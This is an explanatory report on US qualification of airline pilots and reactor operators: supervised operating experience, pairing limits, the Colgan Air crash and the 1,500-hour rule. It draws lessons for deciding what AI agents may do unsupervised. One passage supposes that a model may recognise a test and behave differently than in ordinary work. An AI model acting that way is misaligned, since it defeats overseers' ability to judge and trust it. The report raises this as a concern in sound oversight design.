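# Supervised operating experience for airline pilots and reactor operators, and what it offers for qualifying AI agents

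## How pilots and reactor operators are qualified

In the United States, people need a government licence to fly an airliner or run a nuclear power reactor on their own authority. Each licence covers a named person and a defined kind of work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues pilots' licences, which it calls "certificates", and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactor operators. Airline pilots, copilots and flight engineers held about 104,600 jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics career guide *How to Become an Airline or Commercial Pilot*. The NRC's *Operator Licensing* reports about 3,600 active licensed operators at power reactors.

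Airline pilots and reactor operators must do more than pass a test before they can work unsupervised. They also do the real job beside a qualified person and gain authority in steps. They can lose that authority if they fail a retest or do not practise.

### From student pilot to captain

A future airline captain starts as a student pilot, flying with an instructor. When the instructor judges the student ready for something new, such as a first flight alone, the instructor writes an endorsement in the student's logbook. The FAA describes an endorsement as a statement that someone has completed the training required for a test or specific privilege. An endorsement is one kind of sign-off, meaning a recorded decision by an authorised person that someone may perform a named task.

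The student then earns certificates, and ratings that extend what a certificate allows. *Certificates and ratings issued under this part*, a page of the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), lists six grades of pilot certificate, from student to airline transport pilot. Someone heading for the airlines usually skips the sport and recreational grades and goes from private to commercial pilot. According to BLS, each certificate or rating requires a knowledge test on the ground and a practical test in an aircraft, called a check ride. A commercial pilot may fly for pay, but may not carry paying passengers at night or more than 50 miles from the starting point without an instrument rating, which covers flight in cloud and poor visibility.

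At this stage the pilot can legally fly for pay but has too little experience for an airline. Every pilot on a scheduled airliner must hold the airline transport pilot certificate, which normally requires 1,500 hours of flight time. Many pilots build up hours quickly and cheaply by teaching, so beginners' instructors are often near the start of their own careers.

An airline then hires the pilot as a first officer, the second in command. The new hire completes several weeks of ground school and flight training, and usually earns a type rating during this training, which qualifies them to fly one type of aircraft, such as the Boeing 737. The first officer then flies with passengers aboard under a check pilot, an experienced airline pilot whom the FAA has approved to supervise and assess others. The first officer must also fly 100 hours within 120 days to consolidate the new skills.

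Under contracts between airlines and unions, seniority determines whose turn it is to become captain. But eCFR's *Training Program*, the federal rules on airline training, requires a pilot who has served as second in command on an aeroplane type to complete upgrade training before serving as pilot in command on it. The biggest change is in authority. First officers already take turns flying the aeroplane, but the captain is responsible for it whoever is flying.

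### From plant trainee to senior operator

Reactor operators usually start their careers inside a plant. Power plant operators typically need at least a high school diploma and receive extensive on-the-job training, according to BLS's *Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers*. Most nuclear plants hire newcomers as entry-level, non-licensed operators, according to Excelsior's *How to obtain a Senior Reactor Operator License* (2022). These workers look after pumps, valves and other equipment around the site but do not operate the reactor's controls.

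eCFR's *Operators' Licenses*, the federal rules for reactor operators, defines "controls" narrowly, as the apparatus that directly affects the reactor's power level or its reactivity, a measure of whether the chain reaction is growing, steady or dying away. Operating the controls requires a licence, but a trainee in an approved programme may operate them if a licensed operator or senior operator is present and directing.

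The order of testing and supervised work therefore differs between the two careers. A new airline pilot passes the tests and then flies passengers under supervision, while a reactor trainee spends supervised time at the plant before getting a licence.

Before the examination, the trainee needs several years of related experience, along with classroom, simulator and on-the-job training, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor Operator Licensing*. The trainee must also have made a few significant changes to reactivity or power, at the plant or on a simulator. The company that runs the plant certifies that the applicant is ready. The NRC's examination consists of a written paper and an operating test. An applicant who passes receives an operator's licence and may manipulate the controls. A senior operator may also direct the work of licensed operators, and the senior examination also tests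 that ability.

Some of this may soon change. In September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor regulations, whose aims include more flexibility in licensing control-room staff, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026).

### Five instruments

Both systems combine training, examination, supervised real work, limits on what newcomers may do, and continuing checks, though they use different terms for them. The usual reason given for not relying on one good test is that each method misses different things. That reason explains the design, but it doesn't show how much safety any single rule adds.

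Training also produces evidence about a candidate's skill. An instructor watches a candidate over weeks and sees which mistakes come back. A candidate who needed the same correction six times looks fine to an examiner who sees them on a good day. The airline rules in eCFR use this longer record by requiring airlines to regularly analyse each pilot's results, identify those who show deficiencies or fail repeatedly, and track them through remedial training. The weakness of relying on instructors is that when they vouch for a student, they are also judging their own teaching.

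An examination applies a standard that the instructor does not control, so it can expose bad teaching as well as a weak candidate. For example, the same airline rules let a pilot who progresses well skip some of the planned hours of flight training by passing the flight check early. If the FAA finds that 20 percent of these early checks at one training base have failed over six months, the airline loses this option at that base until the training improves. Examiners can also simulate an engine failure or a coolant leak, which a candidate might never face in years of ordinary work. But an examination covers only a sample of what the candidate must know, on a day for which the candidate has prepared. Reactor examiners choose a representative selection from long lists of topics and infer the candidate's competence in the rest.

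Supervised real work exposes newcomers to unscripted problems such as late flights, tired colleagues and ambiguous instructions. A supervisor can see whether the newcomer notices trouble early and speaks up about it. Check pilots must learn to detect "personal characteristics of an applicant that could adversely affect safety", which are hard to detect in a written exam. But most flights and shifts are uneventful, so a long stretch of good supervised work is weak evidence of how someone would handle an emergency. The supervisor's presence also improves the performance being observed.

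Limits on newcomers cap the harm from faults that everyone has missed, and they allow time for those faults to show while someone else can still step in. Unlike the other measures, they don't detect faults themselves. A student pilot may fly alone but may not carry passengers. A first officer flies beside a captain. A reactor operator may move the controls but may not direct other operators, and the NRC can restrict a licence to particular controls.

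Checks continue after licensing because people forget procedures or fall ill, and engineers modify the plant. Reactor operators go through requalification, a repeating programme of training and tests. Under the reactor rules in eCFR, it must also keep them aware of changes to the plant's design and procedures. A doctor examines them every two years. Both industries also have recency rules, which suspend a privilege if the holder has not used it within a set recent period. These rules need no examiner because lack of practice is enough to suspend the privilege. Periodic checks miss what people do between checks, when they are not preparing for one.

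### Who decides

Employers do much of the work of qualifying pilots and reactor operators, and the regulator keeps control of certain steps.

| Task | US airlines | US power reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Running the training | The airline, or a training centre under contract | The company that runs the plant |
| Vetting the training | The FAA | An industry accrediting board, which the NRC monitors |
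| Giving the practical test for a licence | An FAA inspector, or an examiner whom the FAA has designated | An NRC examiner |
| Supervising real work | A check pilot | A licensed operator or senior operator |
| Retesting | Mainly the airline's check pilots | The company that runs the plant, under NRC inspection |

According to the NRC, plant companies draft about nine in ten licensing examinations. The NRC must approve each draft, and its examiners give every operating test. Employers have a larger role once an operator is licensed, because they both write and give the retests. The NRC inspects each company's programme every other year and can also give its own examination.

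Airlines have a similar arrangement with one more layer. A check pilot works for the airline but needs FAA approval. The eCFR requires each check pilot to conduct a check or supervise a newcomer under observation at least once every 24 months. The observer may be an FAA inspector or an "aircrew designated examiner", an airline employee to whom the FAA has delegated some of its authority to test. The observer, the check pilot and the pilot being assessed may therefore all work for the same airline.

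Employers have a conflict of interest in judging their own candidates, because one that is short of crew has a reason to pass people. But employers also know the equipment and the candidates far better than a visiting official could, and neither regulator has the staff to watch every shift or flight. As a compromise, the regulators supervise the people who judge candidates more closely than the candidates themselves. The FAA also gives an airline's training programme only initial approval at first, then evaluates it and grants final approval if the people who complete it are adequately trained. The instructor or check pilot responsible for a piece of training certifies the trainee's proficiency, and the record must identify that person, so that an investigator knows whom to ask first if the judgement later looks wrong.

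### Simulators, aircraft types and named plants

Pilots and reactor operators cannot safely practise some of their most important skills on real equipment. A plant would not drain coolant from a working reactor to train its staff, for example. When reactor staff rehearse an emergency at the real control panel, the rules let them talk through their actions without touching anything, while in a simulator they can carry those actions out. Airline rules go further and forbid some training in the real aircraft. Pilots must use a simulator to train for low-altitude windshear, a sudden change of wind near the ground.

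Regulators approve simulators for particular uses because how well a simulator can replace the real machine depends on the task. The FAA approves each one for a specific airline's programme, type of aeroplane and manoeuvre. When a modification changes how the aeroplane performs, the simulator must be updated to match. Nuclear plants generally use a plant-referenced simulator, which reproduces the control room and behaviour of one specific plant. For applicants to earn credit on it for changing reactor power, the eCFR requires its models to replicate the most recent load of fuel in that plant's core. The operating test still includes a walk through the plant, and new airline pilots still make their supervised flights in an aeroplane.

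Licences are narrow because of the same concern for detail. Much of an operator's skill is knowing where things are, how quickly the machine responds and which procedure applies, and relying on that knowledge on a different machine can lead to mistakes. The FAA requires a type rating for any aircraft with a turbojet engine or a maximum take-off weight above 12,500 pounds. Broader ratings cover most smaller aeroplanes.

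Reactor licences are narrower still. Excelsior gives the example of a licence for a senior reactor operator at the Turkey Point Nuclear Plant, Units 3 and 4. Manufacturers build many airliners of each type to a common design, but American reactors vary a good deal from site to site. An operator who leaves the company loses the licence, whereas a pilot who changes airlines keeps the type rating, though the new airline must still train the pilot.

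Both boundaries have exceptions. The FAA can designate two aircraft as related and let training or experience on one count towards the other, once someone has shown that the two are similar enough. Where versions of one type differ enough to matter, pilots take extra "differences training". The NRC may waive its examinations for an applicant with extensive recent experience at a comparable plant, provided the applicant has learned the new plant's procedures. Regulators therefore set the scope of a qualification by judging how far skill carries over from one machine to another, and they revise that judgement when they have evidence about a particular pair.

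### The question for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools and acting on real systems. It might read a fault report, change a company's software, test the change and put it into service. It consists of a model version, which is one fixed set of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), together with instructions, tools and the software that runs the model. Anyone who deploys an agent has to decide what it may do without a person watching, and the qualification of pilots and reactor operators offers a well-developed way to do this. But which of the five instruments depend on facts about people that may not hold for software?

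Several such facts are so ordinary that the rules never mention them. A pilot is still the same person the day after passing a check, but a company can replace the model inside an agent overnight and keep the product's name. A pilot also flies only one aeroplane at a time, whereas one model version can run as thousands of simultaneous copies. A fault may therefore appear in all of them, but supervised work by one copy may also count as evidence about the rest.

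Recency rules are based on the assumption that skill fades without use. A model's fixed parameters do not fade, although the tools and systems around it change. Examiners assume that a person who handles a sample of tasks well can handle similar ones. That assumption may be less safe for a model whose abilities are uneven in ways that a human's are not. Examiners also assume that a candidate who is careful in the test will be about as careful at work. People, too, behave more carefully in front of examiners, which is one reason for supervised work and unannounced inspections. The problem may be harder to solve with a model, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it does in ordinary work, and it may treat a supervised trial as another test.

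## New airline pilots flying under a check pilot

"Operating experience" is the FAA's term for the flights a newly tested airline pilot makes under a check pilot. A federal regulation, 14 CFR 121.434, requires these flights. It belongs to part 121, which covers scheduled airlines and the larger charter and cargo operators. According to the FAA's *Removal of Check Pilot Medical Certificate Requirement* (2024), check pilots must make sure that pilots meet the standard on a particular aircraft before releasing them from training, and that those pilots continue to meet it afterwards.

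### Who flies under supervision, and for how long

The FAA's *Pilot Professional Development* (2020) requires newly hired pilots to ride in the cockpit's observer seat, using a working headset, for at least two operating cycles before their operating experience begins. An operating cycle is a complete flight segment consisting of takeoff, climb, en-route portion, descent and landing. The requirement covers pilots who began an airline's introductory ground course on or after 27 April 2022. An airline whose aircraft have no observer seat can ask the FAA to accept another method for up to 12 months at a time.

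Pilots earn no credit towards operating experience itself by watching. A first officer could once meet the requirement by sitting in the cockpit while another first officer did the work, but the FAA ended that option in *Pilot Operating and Experience Requirements* (1995), the rule that introduced much of the present system.

Pilots need operating experience for each aircraft type and each seat, so a first officer who becomes captain on the same aeroplane must gain it again. Flight engineers need 8 to 12 hours, and most new flight attendants need five. Pilots must first finish their training and hold the right certificates. The flights must be real airline flights, except that proving flights and ferry flights also count when the airline has never used the aircraft before.

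The minimum hours for pilots depend on the engines and on the pilot's history. Pilots who have already held the same seat on another aeroplane of the same group, propeller or jet, take "transition" training. Those who have not take "initial" training. The current text in eCFR sets these minimums:

| Pilot | Piston propeller | Turboprop | Jet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain or first officer, initial training | 15 hours | 20 hours | 25 hours |
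| Captain, transition training | 10 hours | 12 hours | 25 hours |
| First officer, transition training | 10 hours | 12 hours | 15 hours |

If an airline's transition programme includes an approved simulator course, its captains must meet the initial-training figures instead, which raises the propeller minimums to 15 and 20 hours.

The supervised flying must include at least four operating cycles, and the newcomer must be the pilot flying on at least two of them. Without that condition, a long-haul pilot could nearly fill 25 hours with two 12-hour flights and land the aeroplane once or not at all. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a pilots' union, supported the condition for this reason.

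Some pilots can replace part of their required hours with extra takeoffs and landings. Each takeoff and landing beyond the required four replaces one hour, up to half the total. Among jet pilots, only captains in transition training may do this. The FAA withdrew the option from new jet captains in 1995 because they needed time with the automated equipment, and from jet first officers because two-person cockpits had given them more responsibility.

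A pilot who used pictures for the preflight inspection during a check must also inspect a real parked aeroplane, inside and out, in front of a check pilot before finishing operating experience.

### Supervising a new captain

A trainee captain does the captain's work, but the check pilot at the other set of controls is legally in command. If the trainee is already a captain and is switching aircraft types, the check pilot may move back to the observer's seat once the trainee has made two takeoffs and landings and shown enough competence. With a first-time captain, the check pilot stays at the controls throughout.

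An FAA inspector must also watch a first-time captain on at least one flight, from takeoff to landing. Before 1995 this rule applied only where the airline's training programme included simulators. Several airlines wanted the FAA to drop the observation, since tens of thousands of pilots had by then trained successfully in simulators. They also complained that inspectors were scarce, that new captains sat idle while waiting for one, and that the inspector might not be qualified on the aircraft. American Airlines and others proposed letting the FAA's designated examiners observe the flight when no inspector was available.

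The FAA refused because it wanted to observe each captain itself before the captain flew unsupervised, validate the airline's training, and check the quality of the airline's check pilots. One observed flight gives little evidence about a captain. It is more useful as a check on the airline, because the inspector is not employed by the airline and can compare what its check pilots approve with what other airlines approve.

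### A hundred hours in 120 days

Captains and first officers must each log at least 100 hours of airline flying on the new type within 120 days. Supervised hours count towards the total, and pilots fly any remaining hours after release. The FAA calls this consolidation, which it defines as gaining proficiency in newly acquired knowledge and skills through practice. In the draft definition, a pilot "becomes proficient" this way. Commenters pointed out that these pilots had already passed a proficiency check, so the FAA changed the wording to "increases proficiency".

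The 120 days start when the pilot passes any part of the flight portion of the type-rating test, or passes a proficiency check. Two pilots who finish testing on the same day can therefore have different deadlines, as an association of regional airlines complained. The FAA kept the early start because it discourages airlines from spreading a test over many weeks.

Only flying under part 121 counts toward the 100 hours. United Airlines and the Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, asked the FAA to require fewer hours of pilots who fly short flights, arguing that a pilot who lands six times a day consolidates skills faster than one who crosses an ocean. The FAA refused. A pilot who flies another of the airline's aircraft types before reaching 100 hours on the new one must take refresher training before returning to it.

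An airline can extend the deadline to 150 days if, by day 120, the pilot completes refresher training or a check pilot observes them on an airline flight and finds that they are still proficient. In 2018 John Vyhnalek, a Boeing 737 captain and check pilot, asked the FAA's lawyers what that observation had to involve. His airline wanted him to approve an extension for a first officer he had last flown with more than two months earlier. Vyhnalek refused because he could not know whether the first officer had kept the necessary skills. The first officer had been away for several weeks with a family emergency. The FAA inspector responsible for the airline had advised that check pilots could sign such extensions at the end of operating experience, which could come as early as day 31.

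The lawyers sided with Vyhnalek. The FAA (2018) replied that a check pilot could judge retained proficiency only by watching the pilot near the end of the 120 days. It also said that if the pilot has not reached 100 hours by day 120, or by day 150 with an extension, all the accumulated hours revert to zero, even if there are 99 of them, and the pilot must requalify. This rule makes more sense if the hours are meant to show that the pilot practised steadily while the training was fresh than if they are just a total to reach.

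### Limits that outlast supervision

Newly released pilots also face restrictions on whom they fly with and in what conditions. Under section 121.438, at least one of the two pilots must have 75 hours of airline flying on that aircraft type, in either seat. The FAA can waive this for a new airline, a type new to an airline's fleet or a newly opened crew base, where there may be no experienced pilots yet.

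The same section restricts first officers with fewer than 100 hours in that seat on the type. Unless the captain is a check pilot, the captain must make every takeoff and landing at airports that the FAA or the airline has designated as special. The captain must also do so when:

- visibility is three-quarters of a mile or less, or the measured visual range along the runway is 4,000 feet or less;
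- water, snow or slush on the runway could affect the aeroplane's performance, or reported braking is worse than "good";
- the crosswind exceeds 15 knots, or there are reports of windshear near the airport;
- the captain thinks it prudent for any other reason.

Alaska Airlines objected that its captains would have to make every landing between September and April or May, and that new first officers could not land at 30 percent of Alaska's airports or at any in Russia. It argued that this would keep pilots away from difficult airports when their knowledge of procedures was freshest. ALPA worried about captains tiring on days with many short flights in bad weather. The FAA answered that a captain too tired to land should not be on duty, and that first officers could gain the experience after their first 100 hours. But the airline had identified a real drawback, because a first officer can reach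 100 hours without ever landing on a slippery runway except beside a check pilot.

New captains also have higher landing minimums, which specify how low a crew may descend without seeing the runway and how much visibility they need to land. Under eCFR's *Landing weather minimums*, section 121.652, captains with fewer than 100 hours in command on the aircraft type must add 100 feet and half a mile, so minimums of 200 feet and half a mile become 300 feet and one mile. Captains with at least 100 hours in command of another airline type can replace up to half the required hours with landings, one for each hour.

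The FAA (1968) added this restriction in July of that year, long before the others. The Air Transport Association called it obsolete in 1995 and asked the FAA to drop it if the agency adopted the new limits, but the FAA kept it.

### One captain's first 120 days

Suppose an airline promotes an Airbus A320 first officer to captain on the Boeing 737, which the pilot has never flown. The pilot already has the 1,000 hours of airline experience needed for command. Because the pilot has never been a jet captain, they take initial training and need the full 25 supervised hours, with no reduction for extra landings. The dates and hours below are invented to show how the counts interact.

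| Date | Day | Hours on the 737 | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 0 | 0 | Passes the first part of the flight test, which starts the 120 days |
| 16 March | 14 | 0 | Begins operating experience, with the check pilot in command |
| 25 March | 23 | 23 | An FAA inspector observes one flight |
| 26 March | 24 | 26 | Completes an eleventh operating cycle and a captain's line check, and leaves supervision |
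| 30 April | 59 | 46 | Has flown only 20 hours in five weeks on reserve |
| 31 May | 90 | 76 | May now fly with a first officer who has fewer than 75 hours on the 737 |
| 26 June | 116 | 90 | A check pilot observes a flight, and the airline extends the deadline to 30 July |
| 9 July | 129 | 100 | Completes consolidation |
| 29 July | 149 | 126 | Reaches 100 hours in command and may use normal weather minimums |

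The captain keeps the 90 hours because of the flight on 26 June. Without that flight or refresher training, the hours would have reverted to zero after 30 June.

The weather restriction lasts longest because it depends on hours in command. The captain's supervised hours count towards the 75-hour and 100-hour totals, but on a literal reading of section 121.652 they do not count towards lifting this restriction, because the check pilot was legally in command. Landings cannot shorten the wait either, because this captain has never commanded another type of airliner.

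If a first officer had already completed consolidation on an aeroplane type, the FAA would not require it again when that pilot became a captain on the same type. ALPA opposed this exception because a captain's skills differ from a first officer's, and because the pilot might have spent years flying another aircraft between the two jobs. The FAA replied that the pilot would already know the aeroplane and would still need operating experience as a captain.

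### Denver and LaGuardia

Two accidents led the FAA to write the 1995 rule. On 15 November 1987, Continental Airlines flight 1713, a DC-9 bound for Boise, crashed on takeoff from Denver. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) *Aircraft Accident Report*, about 27 minutes had passed between de-icing and clearance to take off. The aeroplane's nose came up rapidly on takeoff, and it crashed off the right side of the runway, killing both pilots, a flight attendant and 25 passengers. The NTSB is an independent federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot make rules.

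The captain was experienced but had very little time in the DC-9 and was not used to supervising first officers. The first officer, who was flying, also had little DC-9 experience and had not flown for 24 days. The NTSB attributed the crash to the captain's failure to have the aeroplane de-iced again and to a loss of control as the first officer raised the nose. It also named two contributing factors, quoted in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Douglas DC-9-14 N626TX, Sunday 15 November 1987*. Confusion between the crew and air traffic controllers had delayed the departure, and there were no regulatory or management controls on newly qualified crew members.

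In January 1988 the FAA issued a nonbinding bulletin to airlines on pairing and scheduling inexperienced pilots. The following year USAir flight 5050, a Boeing 737, ran off the end of a runway during takeoff at New York's LaGuardia Airport, killing two people. The captain had only 138 hours in command of airliners. The first officer had not flown for 39 days and was making an unsupervised airline takeoff in a 737 for the first time.

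The FAA traced pairings of two new pilots to the way airlines assign work. Pilots bid for monthly schedules in order of seniority, and the most junior often end up in a reserve pool, waiting days or weeks for a flight, so they get the least practice even though they need it most. Two new pilots are also more likely to fly together because senior pilots have taken the regular schedules.

A joint government and industry committee recommended pairing limits and a consolidation period in 1990, and the FAA made them mandatory five years later. The new limits might not have kept the LaGuardia crew apart. The captain's 138 hours in command would satisfy the 75-hour test if they were on the 737, and hours as a 737 first officer would count too. The consolidation rule gives airlines a reason to keep new pilots flying, but it doesn't forbid a single long gap like the one that came before each accident.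 A pilot who otherwise flew the 60 to 70 hours a month that the FAA gave as average could sit idle for 39 days and still reach 100 hours in time. The separate rule on recent landings allows a gap of 90 days.

The limits on first officers would have applied more directly. Today, the captain would have to make the Denver takeoff if the first officer had fewer than 100 hours in that seat on the DC-9 and there was snow on the runway.

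The numbers in the rule are compromises. ALPA and the NTSB wanted 100 hours for pairing. Several airlines and trade groups preferred 75, though three of them conceded that the figure might be arbitrary. The committee wanted to exempt pilots changing types, but the FAA rejected that exemption, which could have put a new captain with 25 hours on the aeroplane beside a first officer with 15. Copying these thresholds for AI agents would mean adopting compromises based on airline schedules and human memory.

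The airlines also disagreed with the FAA about how many pilots would miss the deadline. The FAA estimated that 90 percent would finish within 120 days and the rest within 150. Horizon Air expected up to 20 percent of its pilots to miss the deadline. ALPA thought airlines could avoid the problem by giving new pilots regular schedules until they had their 100 hours.

The FAA used a forecast to justify the rule's cost. The two accidents had killed 30 of the 145 people aboard. The FAA projected two similar accidents over the next ten years and assumed that the rule would prevent at least one of them. It valued that benefit at $65 million in present value, against costs of a little over $30 million, but acknowledged that it was uncertain how much of the benefit would come from the rule. It also described pilot inexperience as the probable cause of both accidents, although the NTSB had listed the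 lack of controls on new crews only as a contributing factor in the Denver accident. The two accidents are good evidence of a hazard, but they cannot show how much 75 or 100 hours of experience reduces it.

### Crews who had just met

The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) began with all 293 accidents to part 121 airlines between 1978 and 1990. Of these, 75 had received a major investigation, and in 37 of those the NTSB had cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. (One of the 37 was officially an "incident".) The investigators then searched the files for features that the crews had in common.

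The captain and first officer were on their first day flying together in 11 of the 15 accidents for which this was known (73 percent), and on their first flight together in 7 of 16 (44 percent). For comparison, the NTSB asked four airlines how long crews stayed together during a randomly chosen month in 1993. If a crew typically flies 20 flights together, about one flight in 20 is a first flight. By this method, 2.8 to 10.5 percent of ordinary flights were a crew's first together. Only two airlines could supply figures for first days, which were 6.8 and 30.3 percent.

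Missing records are a serious weakness here. In 21 of the 37 accidents, the NTSB did not know whether the crew was on its first flight together. Even if none of those 21 crews was on its first flight together, the share would be 7 in 37, or 19 percent, well above the rate at any of the four airlines in the comparison. The headline figure of 73 percent, for crews on their first day together, is less secure. Under the same pessimistic assumption, it falls to 11 in 37, or 30 percent, which is about the rate at the small passenger airline.

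The comparison has other problems. The airlines' figures came from 1993, after the last accident in the sample, and four airlines may not represent the industry. The NTSB also selected accidents in which it had already faulted the crew, and it cautioned that many factors affect a crew at once. A 1986 NASA experiment gives some independent support. Researchers gave crews the same simulated flight and found that pilots who had recently flown together made fewer serious errors than those who had not.

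The study offers less support for limits based on experience. Of the 32 first officers with records, 17 were in their first year in that job at their airline. The NTSB also compared the first officers' hours in that seat and aircraft type with those of 1,649 first officers at four airlines. The accident group appeared inexperienced compared with first officers at one major airline, but typical compared with those at the other. The NTSB drew no conclusion from the comparison. Experience also differs from familiarity between crew members, and section 121.438 allows two pilots with thousands of hours on a type to fly together even if they have never met before.

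In 31 of the 37 accidents in the study, one pilot failed to notice or challenge the other's error. In 17, a captain made a poor decision, often by failing to act, and the first officer did not object. The NTSB reasoned that a captain's inaction gives the first officer no obvious moment to speak. If a captain continues an approach that should be abandoned, the first officer can keep waiting a few more seconds, hoping the captain will act. Objecting may also seem like a challenge to the captain's authority.

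In *Safety Recommendation* (1994), a letter to the FAA, the NTSB asked for changes to what pilots practise during operating experience. It wanted airlines to train check pilots to encourage first officers to challenge captains, and to give new first officers enough practice at monitoring the pilot who is flying. Captains would practise both giving and receiving challenges. The 1995 rule did make first officers do the job instead of watching it, as the NTSB had asked after the Denver accident. But section 121.434 still sets minimum hours and cycles, and doesn't require a new first officer to practise challenging a captain before the check pilot leaves.

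## The 1,500-hour rule after the Colgan Air crash

The limits that followed the Denver and LaGuardia crashes apply to pilots whom an airline has already hired and trained. In 2010 Congress raised the amount of flying that first officers must do before an airline can use them. This requirement, which pilots call the 1,500-hour rule, followed the Colgan Air crash, in which both pilots had well over 1,500 hours.

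### Flight 3407

On the night of 12 February 2009, Continental Connection flight 3407, a Bombardier Q400 turboprop operated by the regional airline Colgan Air, was approaching Buffalo, New York, from Newark. The NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010) reconstructs the last minute from the recorders. The captain, who was flying, cut the power almost to idle to slow down for landing, and the crew lowered the landing gear. Airspeed fell from about 180 knots to 131 in less than half a minute. The instruments showed the danger in time for the pilots to act, but neither did.

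Then the stick shaker went off, vibrating the control column to warn that the wing was close to a stall, in which it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. A pilot should respond by lowering the nose and adding power. The captain added power but pulled the nose up, and the NTSB found that his pull caused the stall. When a second device, the stick pusher, pushed the nose down to help the aeroplane recover, he pulled against that too. The first officer retracted the flaps, contrary to the airline's stall procedure. About 27 seconds after the first warning, the aeroplane hit a house, killing all 49 people aboard and one person on the ground.

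The NTSB gave the captain's response to the stick shaker as the probable cause. It listed four contributing factors:

- the crew did not monitor the airspeed;
- they chatted below 10,000 feet, where the rules forbid conversation unrelated to the flight;
- the captain managed the flight poorly;
- Colgan had inadequate procedures for choosing and managing speeds in icing conditions.

Ice had built up on the aeroplane, but not enough to stop the crew from controlling it. Fatigue probably impaired both pilots, though the NTSB could not tell how much. The first officer had commuted overnight from Seattle.

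Their experience looked like this:

| | Captain | First officer |
|---|---|---|
| Total hours when Colgan hired them | 618 | 1,470 |
| Of those, hours in real instrument conditions | 38 | 6 |
| Total hours at the crash | 3,379 | 2,244 |
| Hours on the Q400 | 111 | 774 |

The first officer was 30 hours short of today's standard minimum when she joined Colgan. She had been a flight instructor in and around Phoenix, Arizona, where another 30 hours would not have given her experience of icing. About six minutes before the crash, she told the captain that she had "never seen icing conditions" before joining Colgan.

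The rule's effect is harder to judge in the captain's case. Colgan hired him in 2005 with 618 hours, too few to qualify today by any route. But by 2009 he had more than twice the minimum, including 1,030 hours in command, and his test record is a better guide to his flying than his hours. He failed FAA practical tests at the first attempt in 1991, 2002, 2004 and 2007, and failed a routine Colgan check in 2006. Each time he retrained on what he had failed and then passed. He disclosed only one of the first three failures when he applied, and a Colgan executive later said that the airline would have dismissed him if it had known. The NTSB concluded that he had never built a good foundation in instrument flying, and that nobody had identified and dealt with the weakness.

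Supervised line flying had not exposed it either. The check pilot who flew with the captain on his first Q400 flights called his performance good. The captain had also flown the 100 hours needed for consolidation, well within the 120 days allowed.

The NTSB made 25 new recommendations to the FAA, on subjects including stall training, monitoring, leadership, fatigue and training records. It did not call for more total flight hours in any of them.

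### What Congress and the FAA required

Before the crash, a first officer on most airline flights needed only a commercial certificate with an instrument rating, which a pilot could earn in as few as 190 hours. Airlines usually asked for more, and Colgan's minimum of 600 hours was typical for a regional airline at the time.

The FAA began asking for views on first officers' qualifications in February 2010 and set up an industry committee that July. Before the committee reported, Congress passed the Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act of 2010, which President Obama signed in August. The act gave airlines three years to make sure that every pilot held an airline transport pilot certificate, and set a minimum of 1,500 hours for that certificate. The deadline would apply even if the FAA wrote no rule.

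The Act let the FAA accept fewer hours from pilots who had taken "specific academic training courses" if it judged that the courses would improve safety more than requiring the full hours would. The FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) created a restricted certificate under this provision. Its holders may serve only as first officers in two-pilot crews.

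| Route to a first officer's seat | Minimum hours | Minimum age |
|---|---|---|
| Full certificate | 1,500 | 23 |
| Restricted, no special background | 1,500 | 21 |
| Restricted, associate's or bachelor's degree with 30 credits in aviation | 1,250 | 21 |
| Restricted, bachelor's degree with 60 credits in aviation | 1,000 | 21 |
| Restricted, military pilot | 750 | 21 |

Graduates must also have trained for their commercial certificate and instrument rating through the university or a flight school tied to it. Everyone takes the same written and practical tests, whatever their route.

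Sections 61.159 and 61.160 of the Code of Federal Regulations also set out what kinds of flying the hours must include. For the full certificate, a pilot needs 500 hours of cross-country flying, 50 hours in aeroplanes with more than one engine, and 250 hours as pilot in command or doing that job under supervision. No more than 100 hours of the total can be in a simulator. The pilot also needs 75 hours of instrument flying, but can log those in clear air while wearing a hood that hides the view outside.

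The cross-country requirement proved hard to meet. The University of North Dakota surveyed flight instructors at 17 college programmes and calculated that an average instructor would reach 2,100 total hours before logging 500 hours cross-country. The FAA responded by requiring only 200 cross-country hours for the restricted certificate, while leaving the total hours unchanged. It expected new first officers to gain the remaining cross-country hours at the airline.

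Since August 2014, candidates have also had to complete a course before taking the written test, with 30 hours in the classroom and 10 in simulators. It covers subjects such as stalls, icing and high-altitude flight. The Act had called for enough flight hours "in difficult operational conditions". The FAA listed this course as the way the rule carries out that requirement, so a candidate can meet it without flying through bad weather.

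Before the new minimum, an airline could hire a first officer with a few hundred hours, who would then fly more than 1,000 hours beside a captain before reaching the 1,500 needed for command. Once first officers started with 1,500 hours, the rules no longer guaranteed that time beside a captain. The FAA therefore added section 121.436, which requires 1,000 hours of airline service before a pilot may act as an airline captain. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot Qualification*, those hours are mainly time as an airline first officer. Command time in some charter and shared-ownership operations also counts, as do up to 500 hours in command of large military aeroplanes.

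Delta thought 750 hours would be enough, since a pilot takes about 18 months to fly them and in that time encounters every season, mechanical faults and difficult passengers. Boeing and JetBlue objected that no number of hours guarantees the experience the rule is meant to secure. The captain of flight 3407 would have met the requirement anyway. He had flown at least 1,700 hours at Colgan when he was not captain, even assuming that none of his 618 earlier hours were in command.

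### A $6.4 billion requirement with no identified benefit

The FAA estimated that Congress's requirement for first officers to hold the certificate would cost $6.4 billion over 20 years, less $2.3 billion saved by the reduced-hour routes to the certificate. It listed the benefits as "No Identifiable Accident Benefits".

That entry was based on a review of accidents in which the first officer had fewer than 1,500 hours. The FAA's accident investigators traced those accidents to problems that the new course and the type rating would address, and found no relationship between the accidents and the certificate requirement. Even if the certificate requirement were credited with the whole benefit of preventing them, that benefit would be $16 million. The FAA estimated that the course and type rating would cost $313 million and produce $577 million in benefits.

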